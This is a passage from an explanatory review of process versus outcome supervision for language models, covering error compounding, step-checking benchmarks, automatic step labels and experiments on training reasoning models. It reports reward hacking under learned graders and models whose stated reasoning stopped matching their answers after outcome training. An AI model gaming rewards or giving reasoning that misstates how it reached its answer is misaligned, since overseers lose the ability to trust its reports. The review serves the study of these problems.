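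### How one mistake leads to more

The formula doesn't cover how a missed mistake affects later steps. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies this for systems that learn by copying an expert. For example, recordings of a good driver contain only situations that a good driver gets into. If a program that learned to drive from them drifts to the edge of the road, it has no example to follow and may keep making mistakes until the end of the trip.

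Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in familiar situations, and T the number of steps. The learner has roughly a Tε chance of making a first mistake at some point, and that can lead to mistakes on up to T steps. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as T²ε. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, that limit is 10, and a learner that never recovers from its first mistake makes about 5. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the expected number of mistakes, because the learner is twice as likely to make a first mistake and has twice as many steps left when it does.

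Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation the learner got into. Developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat. The extra cost is then at most roughly uTε, which grows in proportion to the task's length, T. Here ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.3.

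This works only if the expert could recover. When one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the limit is again proportional to T². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise concludes that, in the worst case, no method of consulting an expert can improve on plain copying.

DAgger's corrections teach a model to recover from its own mistakes. This is a good theoretical reason to give a model feedback on steps it wrote itself, which training on reference text doesn't do. On-policy distillation also gives this kind of feedback. Labels that stop at the first mistake give only part of the benefit, because they show the model where it went wrong but not how to recover.

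### Models that copy their own errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models carry out a long task when they already have the plan and all the facts. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

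A constant error rate doesn't explain this, because accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model had correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so the length of the conversation didn't explain their mistakes, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose.

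Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. If so, catching an error early helps more than the formula for q suggests, because it also protects the accuracy of later steps.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so the models seem to have ignored the mistakes rather than detected and corrected them. Reasoning models could also do far more in one go. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432, though developers have since replaced both models.

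An agent's work is much more complex than keeping a running total, and the same problem may be harder to avoid there. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed agent runs from three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. In one shopping task, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough estimates because people can often disagree about whether an agent's step was wrong.

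### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took error correction to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but almost never with many more.

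Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The program repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other, and only then went on to the next move.

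If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins the vote with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Here k is the required lead, and p must be above 0.5. The worst case is when all the wrong answers agree, since otherwise they split the vote. At 99% accuracy, a lead of three gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong about once in 1,000 answers, so a lead of three was enough, and it solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

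Voting needs small steps because the winning answers have to match exactly. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would write a flawless run of 1,000 moves about once in 23,000 tries, so getting several matching ones would take too many tries to be practical.

The errors weren't fully independent, even in such a uniform task. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong far more often when the researchers accepted very long or badly formatted answers, which seem to be signs that the model is confused. Discarding those answers reduced the problem, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

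Sinha and colleagues found that voting on each turn barely improved their running totals. A likely reason is that their model could see its entire history, including its mistakes, while each of Meyerson and colleagues' calls started fresh. When Sinha and colleagues showed a model only the most recent turns, it too kept going for longer.

The puzzle is unusually well suited to this method. The prompt supplied a strategy that works, and every move has one right answer that the model usually finds. Moves were accepted based on agreement among copies of one model, without an overseer judging them. The result is still strong evidence that correcting each step can keep a very long task on track once someone has found a good way to divide it. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems can be divided this way.

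### Finding the first wrong step

Most work has no such reliable majority, so someone has to find the mistakes. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,400 solutions by 12 models to mathematics problems from school to olympiad level. A checker has to identify the first wrong step or say that there is none. This was difficult even for the experts who prepared the answers, although they had doctoral-level training and could see reference solutions. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed.

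Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step rose from 3.5% for school problems to 51.8% for the hardest set. Checking only the answer therefore misses more faulty reasoning as problems get harder.

A checker can fail by passing a flawed solution or by rejecting a sound one. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) adds a third kind of failure, which is to reject a flawed solution but blame the wrong step. The model may then redo good work and keep the mistake. The table gives scores on the hardest ProcessBench problems, in per cent, as listed by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*:

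| Checker | First mistake correctly located | Sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, a process reward model with automatic labels | 14.2 | 73.0 |
| Process reward model trained on PRM800K | 29.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, prompted to check | 19.0 | 96.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted to check | 74.8 | 91.7 |
| GPRM-14B, a process reward model from November 2026 | 72.5 | 78.3 |

Qwen2.5-Math-72B reliably accepted good work but located fewer than one mistake in five. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, did better on both measures than a specialised reward model from 2026, though the reward model is small.

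More recent scores come from Hard2Verify, a benchmark with longer solutions. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports 85.8 out of 100 for GPT-5 and 83.9 for GPT-5.4, on a measure that combines the share of wrong steps caught with the share of right steps accepted. The two tests used different prompts, so the lower score doesn't mean the newer model is a worse checker. The best specialised process reward models score between 35 and 60. Agents' mistakes seem harder to locate than mathematical ones. GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt found the earliest mistake in 28% of failed agent runs, and GPRM-14B found it in 54%.

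GPRM does well partly because it uses the steps that come after the one it is evaluating. When Zhang and colleagues removed those later steps, the model flagged the wrong step in 37.6% of cases, compared with 15.7% when it had them. The difference was largely because the later steps showed that some odd-looking steps were useful detours.

A check meant to catch a mistake before the next step can't use what later steps would reveal, though a check used only for training can wait until the solution is complete. During a search, GPRM avoids this problem by having the model finish each candidate solution before judging the current step, which takes extra computation. That is possible for a proof, but an agent can't always send an email provisionally to see what it would do next.

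### Flaws outside mathematics

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets of sound and flawed reasoning, covering medicine, science and mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. They asked whether a checker could tell that something was wrong, and also whether it could name the flaw that experts had identified. These are some of the results for o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and for people, in per cent:

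| Material | Checker | Flawed items caught | Sound items accepted | Flaw correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to hard science questions | o3-mini | 95.8 | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| Sentences about Lojban | o3-mini | 90.3 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Sentences about Lojban | one expert | 86.7 | 98.8 | 86.7 |
| Sentences about surgery | o3-mini | 84.7 | 94.1 | 81.9 |
| Sentences about surgery | three clinicians, by majority | 89.7 | 91.5 | 84.6 |
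| Sentences about law | o3-mini | 48.5 | 92.4 | 45.9 |
| Sentences about law | one lawyer | 81.6 | 96.4 | 58.7 |

On the science questions, o3-mini caught nearly every flawed solution but also rejected almost half of the sound ones. When it rejected a flawed solution, it often gave the wrong reason. A rejection is enough to prompt another attempt, but someone who wants to repair the step, or to know whether the checker understood it, also needs the reason.

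Models sometimes find flaws better than human experts do. On medical questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, a single clinician caught 44% of the flawed answers and named the recorded flaw in 34%, while o3-mini named it in 66%. The clinicians often disagreed, which explains some of their low score.

The hardest items were explanations that reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model named the flaw in 24% of them and a human programmer in 26%. Annotators also disagreed a lot on these items, so some of the flaws may be debatable. Still, step checking seems to be weakest on this kind of mistake, which outcome supervision can't detect.

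### Whether models can correct themselves

The easiest way to check a model's steps is to have the same model review them. Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) and Ryo Kamoi and colleagues (2024), both cited by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, argue that general language models struggle to find and correct their own reasoning errors without outside feedback.

Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total before each addition, with mixed results. Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context window, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner than without rechecking. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

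Reasoning models have improved a great deal since then, and they often abandon a bad approach partway through. GPT-5's score on Hard2Verify shows that a strong model can find most mistakes in a written solution when asked to, but it doesn't measure how often the model finds its own mistakes as it works. *ExComm* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by recording the step where an agent introduces each error and the step, if any, where it recovers. However, the critic that identifies these steps has a reference solution, which nobody has for new work.

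### Where checks fail

A model that misunderstands a question may well misunderstand it again when it checks the answer. If one mistake in five comes from a misunderstanding that the worker and the checker share, repeated checks can't catch more than 80% of mistakes. At 99% accuracy per step, the success rate over 100 steps then can't rise above about 82%. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using different models, so that the errors have less in common. Neither helps with a misconception that all the available models learned from the same texts.

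False alarms do the most harm when a person has to deal with them. Suppose a check catches 86% of mistakes and accepts 86% of good steps, roughly in line with GPT-5's score on Hard2Verify. In a 100-step task with one mistake, it will raise about 14 false alarms and usually catch the mistake. If the model can redo each rejected step, it needs about 17% more attempts, and the task still succeeds about 85% of the time. But a person who has to investigate every alarm will find that nearly all are false, and may stop looking carefully.

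Redoing steps also fails if the checker consistently rejects the right answer to a particular step, perhaps because the answer looks surprising. The model will then redo the step until it produces a wrong answer that the checker accepts, which is worse than having no check.

Even a perfect check on every step can miss mistakes in how the steps fit together. Suppose one subtask correctly calculates that a journey is 100 kilometres, and another correctly calculates how much fuel a van needs for 100 miles. Both calculations pass their checks, but the van carries too much fuel. Checks on single steps can miss multi-step reward hacking for the same reason, so they are no substitute for testing the result where that is possible.

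## Whether feedback on steps trains better models than feedback on results

A training method that makes AI systems easier to oversee won't last if it also makes them worse at their work, and Reppert and colleagues feared this would happen with process supervision. The third point of dispute is therefore competitiveness. It mostly concerns step labels, because few researchers have trained models with the other kinds of process supervision and compared them with models trained by a strong outcome-based method.

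The studies by Uesato and colleagues and by Lightman and colleagues left the question open. Uesato's team had too few step labels to train a generator well, and Lightman's team didn't try. Training a generator takes far more labels than people can supply, so researchers looked for ways to produce labels automatically.

### Step labels made from an answer key

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, label a step by testing where it leads. A model called the completer takes the solution up to and including that step and finishes it several times. A program then compares each final answer with the key. There are two versions of the label:

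soft label = share of the continuations that reach the right answer

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

Take the three boxes of pens again, where the right answer is 6. Suppose that the completer finishes each partial solution eight times, with these invented results:

| Solution so far | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
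| the question alone | 6 | 0.75 | none |
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 6 = 30 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 × 12 = 35 | 3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 3 × 12 = 35, then 35 − 6 = 30 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Three continuations from the 35 still reach the correct answer, either because the completer corrects the error or because it makes a second one that cancels the first. Three are enough for the line to count as correct under the hard label. The false subtraction leads to the correct answer even more often, since every continuation from 30 gives 6.

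The method gets all its information from final answers, which it passes back to the steps, and it never checks whether 3 × 12 is 35. The changes in the chance of success after each line show this. They are +0.125, +0.125 and 0 in the sound solution, and −0.375, +0.625 and 0 in the flawed one. Both sets add up to +0.25 because the changes must sum to the final result, 1, minus the chance of success at the start, 0.75.

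Passing the result back to the steps is still useful. Under GRPO with an answer key, the "35" got the same credit as everything else in the flawed solution, but with this method it gets a penalty. However, the line that hides the mistake gets more credit than any other line in either solution. Labels like these also depend on later results, which MONA is designed to exclude.

Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 160 steps they had marked by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. Adding more continuations made these labels less accurate, because each continuation is another chance to reach the right answer by luck. They labelled the full dataset of about 440,000 solutions with a much smaller completer.

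They then trained generators on the step scores. These are the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, in per cent of problems solved:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Then fine-tuning on its own solutions with right answers | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| Or reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| Or reinforcement learning with step scores | 84.1 | 33.0 |

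Step scores led to results about two points higher than outcome scores did, and they also did better with a second small model. However, the outcome scores came from a reward model that estimated whether each answer was right, although the researchers could have checked the answers against a key. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether step scores beat an exact answer check.

The reward model also lost its advantage over majority voting after it was used to train the generator. Before reinforcement learning, the reward model picked a right answer from 256 attempts on 37.3% of MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the reward model scored 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%.

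### What the automatic labels teach

Alibaba's Qwen team tried to build a process reward model from such labels and was disappointed. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from continuations with labels from people and from a language model that read each step. The team tested the resulting reward models on choosing the best of eight solutions, with results averaged over seven benchmarks, and on finding the first mistake in ProcessBench solutions. The ProcessBench score is out of 100 and also counts sound solutions correctly accepted.

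| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Right answers chosen, % | Mistake-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, from PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The reward model trained on human labels was the best at finding mistakes, even though it had far fewer labels to learn from. But it was slightly worse at choosing answers than the one trained on Qwen's continuations. None of the four reward models beat a majority vote, which got 66.2%.

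Zhang and colleagues explain that the choosing test counts only final answers, and the solver often reaches right answers by bad reasoning, so a strict reward model loses points for rejecting some of those solutions. When they looked only at solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the mistake in 3.8% of cases, and the one trained on human labels did so in 38.2%.

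Some process reward models seem to have turned into outcome reward models. In four public models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest step score fell on the last line in more than 40% of solutions. That line usually contains the answer, so in those cases the answer determined how the solution ranked.

To fix this, they kept an example only if the continuations and the judge model agreed on where the first mistake was. This left about 40% of the data, which worked about as well as the judge's labels on the full set. Their final 7-billion-parameter reward model, built from a larger filtered dataset, chose the right answer 67.6% of the time and scored 73.5 at finding mistakes. So automatic labels can be good, but the improvement came from adding a judge that reads the steps.

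### How far answer checks can go

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason at length with no feedback on its steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It earned one reward for a right answer or a program that passed its tests, and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the correct tags. The developers skipped training on worked solutions because they suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

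R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This 62-point gain is far larger than the two-point gain from step scores in Math-Shepherd, although the models are too different for a direct comparison. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

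DeepSeek tried process reward models and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons: steps are hard to define, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and takes extra computation to retrain. The developers found such models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. They published no figures from these attempts, and they caution that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

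The third reason also applies to outcome reward models, and DeepSeek chose not to use those for reasoning tasks either. It used learned reward models only for general requests, such as writing, where no program can check the answer. It also limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. R1 is therefore at least as much evidence that exact checks train better models than learned graders do as it is evidence for giving feedback on results instead of steps.

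R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This feedback on the reasoning made it more readable but made the model slightly less capable. The reward measured the language of the steps, not whether they were correct.

### What the theory proves

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome supervision isn't inherently much harder to learn from than process supervision. In their setting, every step of an attempt earns a reward. Process data includes each reward, while outcome data includes only the total.

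Their method starts with a set of candidate rules for rewarding steps. It chooses the rule whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals, then uses that rule to fill in the missing step rewards. After that, a developer can use any algorithm designed for process data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted total reward of a new way of acting is at most about:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

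H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, and N is the number of candidate rules. C measures coverage. For example, C is 10 if the new way of acting takes some action in some situation ten times as often as the recorded attempts did, and no other action has a higher ratio.

The result is surprising because a candidate rule could score one step too high and the next too low by the same amount, so that the errors cancel, as the two mistakes about the pens do. The proof relies on many recorded attempts passing through the same situation. If some attempts reach 35 and then subtract correctly, a rule that fits only the attempts where the errors cancel will get their totals wrong.

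To keep the error below a fixed level, n has to grow in proportion to H³, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the data this guarantee requires by eight. This is far less than the exponential growth suggested by earlier reasoning about whole attempts. In this sense, outcome supervision is no harder "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps.

The theorem's assumptions make it less relevant to language models than it first appears:

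- The recorded attempts must cover the situations that matter. For a model that writes one token at a time, the situation is all the text so far, so two different beginnings never meet again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole attempts, and C can grow exponentially with length.
- One of the candidate rules must be the true one, and the total must really be the sum of the step rewards. An answer check doesn't work like this, because it gives the flawed pens solution full marks despite two false lines. The theorem compares an itemised bill with its total, and a wrong item still shows up in the total.
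- The proof counts how much data a method needs, but not how much computation. Finding the best rule in a large set could be impractical.
- The rewards must measure what the designers want. The theorem therefore can't tell a developer which kind of feedback is easier to hack.

It also covers only data that someone has already collected, while a model in reinforcement learning has to find good attempts itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to this case. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals alone when the situations the system can reach aren't too varied. But it also constructs a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed with outcome feedback grows exponentially with *d*, the number of dimensions of the reward rule. With step feedback, existing methods need a number that grows only with *d*². Step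 feedback can therefore require far fewer attempts, though the proof doesn't show how often real tasks are like this.

Jia and colleagues also prove a result about labels of the kind Math-Shepherd uses. If developers reward each step by the chance of success after it, then in some problems the behaviour that maximises this reward falls short of the best possible result by at least a third of the maximum. If they instead reward each step by how much it *changes* the chance of success, the behaviour with the best results also earns the most reward.

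In the pens problem, for example, the model could follow 3 × 12 = 36 with a line that adds nothing, such as "so we have a number of pens". The chance of success stays at 0.875, so the first method gives another 0.875 of reward for that line, while the second gives none. The second method's rewards add up to the final result minus a constant, so a model can't increase its total reward without getting better results.

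### Better moves, worse reasons

DeepSeek objected to learned graders and uncertain step labels. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided both by training models on chess, where a program can check many intermediate claims exactly or nearly exactly.

They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples with a fixed layout. Each example listed three possible moves, what each would capture, how the game might continue and the player's resulting chance of winning. A program could extract these claims and check them against the rules and Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. During reinforcement learning, one version earned rewards only for its layout and chosen move. The other also earned rewards for accurate claims, with more weight on the kinds it still got wrong.

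| Model and training | Best move found, % | Average error in stated chance of winning, points | Chosen move is the one its own analysis rates highest, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, examples only | 21.2 | 31.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, then outcome rewards | 53.4 | 45.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, then outcome and step rewards | 53.6 | 21.8 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, examples only | 21.5 | 34.6 | 97.8 |
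| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then outcome rewards | 54.1 | 73.2 | 31.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then outcome and step rewards | 54.5 | 28.6 | 98.5 |

Outcome rewards more than doubled how often the models found the best move, but their analysis got worse. By the end, the second model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. Qwen3-8B also learned to list the same move more than once instead of comparing different ones. Step rewards prevented this without reducing accuracy, but they didn't noticeably improve it either.

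Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a much smaller model. Adding step rewards to outcome rewards barely changed accuracy, which went from 76.0% to 76.3%. But the share of correct arithmetic steps rose from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of final answers that matched the model's own reasoning rose from 62.1% to 88.9%. Uesato and colleagues reported the same pattern of similar answers and very different reasoning in 2022, but Kim and colleagues found it in models trained directly on step rewards.

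Part of the improvement was to be expected, since the researchers measured the reasoning with the same kinds of checks they had used to assign rewards. That overlap does not explain the damage from outcome training. In a separate comparison of models with about the same accuracy at finding moves, three language models gave higher ratings to the reasoning of those trained with step rewards, by 3.4 to 2.6 and 3.3 to 2.3 on a five-point scale. The other models had not been given the structured examples, so the tidier layout of the step-trained models' reasoning may account for some of the difference.

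Even when a model's analysis agrees with the move it chose, the analysis may not have produced the move. Few subjects have a checker like Stockfish. These experiments show what exact step checks can do, but a learned process reward model may do much worse.

### When every attempt fails

Outcome rewards provide little training signal on very hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question. At that group size, about 81% of groups will contain a correct answer if the model solves the problem once in ten tries, but fewer than 2% will if it solves the problem once in a thousand.

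*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses step feedback only when every answer in a group of attempts is wrong. Otherwise, the model learns from the outcome alone. The step feedback compares each attempt with a reference solution that the model wrote after seeing the right answer. A step scores well if it makes the rest of the reference solution more probable. In tests on reading comprehension and medical questions, the method did better than strong outcome-based alternatives.

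Like Math-Shepherd's labels, these scores come from an answer key and not from anyone judging the steps. But they let the model learn from a failed group, which an answer check can't do.

Judging only the final result also leaves out a lot when a task involves several tools. Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) collected 485 questions for *ToolComp* that require a chain of actions, such as searching the web, looking up share prices and running a calculation. Annotators labeled each of the model's steps and rewrote any bad step before the model continued, so each later label applied to a step that followed from sound work.

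Nath and colleagues had a language model produce similar labels to train process reward models. These models beat outcome reward models by 19% at picking a correct answer from a base model's attempts, and by 11% when the attempts came from a fine-tuned model. This extends Lightman and colleagues' result beyond mathematics and science exams. It has the same limit, because the study used the reward models to rank finished attempts, not to train the model that made them.

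### Proofs, where the steps are the result

A mathematical proof has no final number to compare with a key, so the only way to check the result is to check the reasoning. DeepSeekMath-V2, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues released in 2025, uses one model to grade complete proofs for rigour and trains another to write proofs that earn good grades. Each proof gets a single grade, so the feedback is on the whole response, but the grader has to follow the steps to assign it. DeepSeek avoided this kind of learned grader for R1, but proofs have no answer key to use instead.

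Proof assistants such as Lean remove the need for a learned grader. A person or a model writes the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if every inference follows from the rules. Rewarding a model whenever Lean accepts its proof is outcome supervision by definition. Yet the model can't earn the reward with two mistakes that cancel, because Lean would reject a false step such as 3 × 12 = 35 whatever came next. Lean also reports where a proof fails, which gives developers a step label without extra grading.

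Machine checking is a limited form of oversight. Lean checks that a proof supports the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what it should. A proof can also pass without anyone understanding it, so machine checking offers excellent error correction but sometimes very little transparency. Most work outside mathematics and software has no formal language in which a program could check every step.

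### Which side wins on which measure

Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen's large outcome reward model with its process reward model of the same size. The outcome model chose a right answer 68.9% of the time and the process model 69.3%, but at finding mistakes they scored 38.9 and 78.3. The process model is therefore well worth using for a developer who has to rely on the reasoning, though it adds little for one who wants only right answers.

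The results from training generators support the same conclusion. Where a program can check the answer exactly, outcome supervision is simpler and cheaper, and no experiment described here shows step rewards producing much higher accuracy. Step feedback clearly produces sounder written reasoning if the step checks are accurate. It also seems better for problems that a model almost never solves, although there is less evidence for this.

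Several developers already use process supervision in the broad sense, because they have adopted on-policy distillation, which gives feedback on intermediate parts. OpenAI is reluctant to grade reasoning traces because of concerns about monitoring, not performance. A company could therefore find that step rewards improve its models' reasoning and still decide not to use them.
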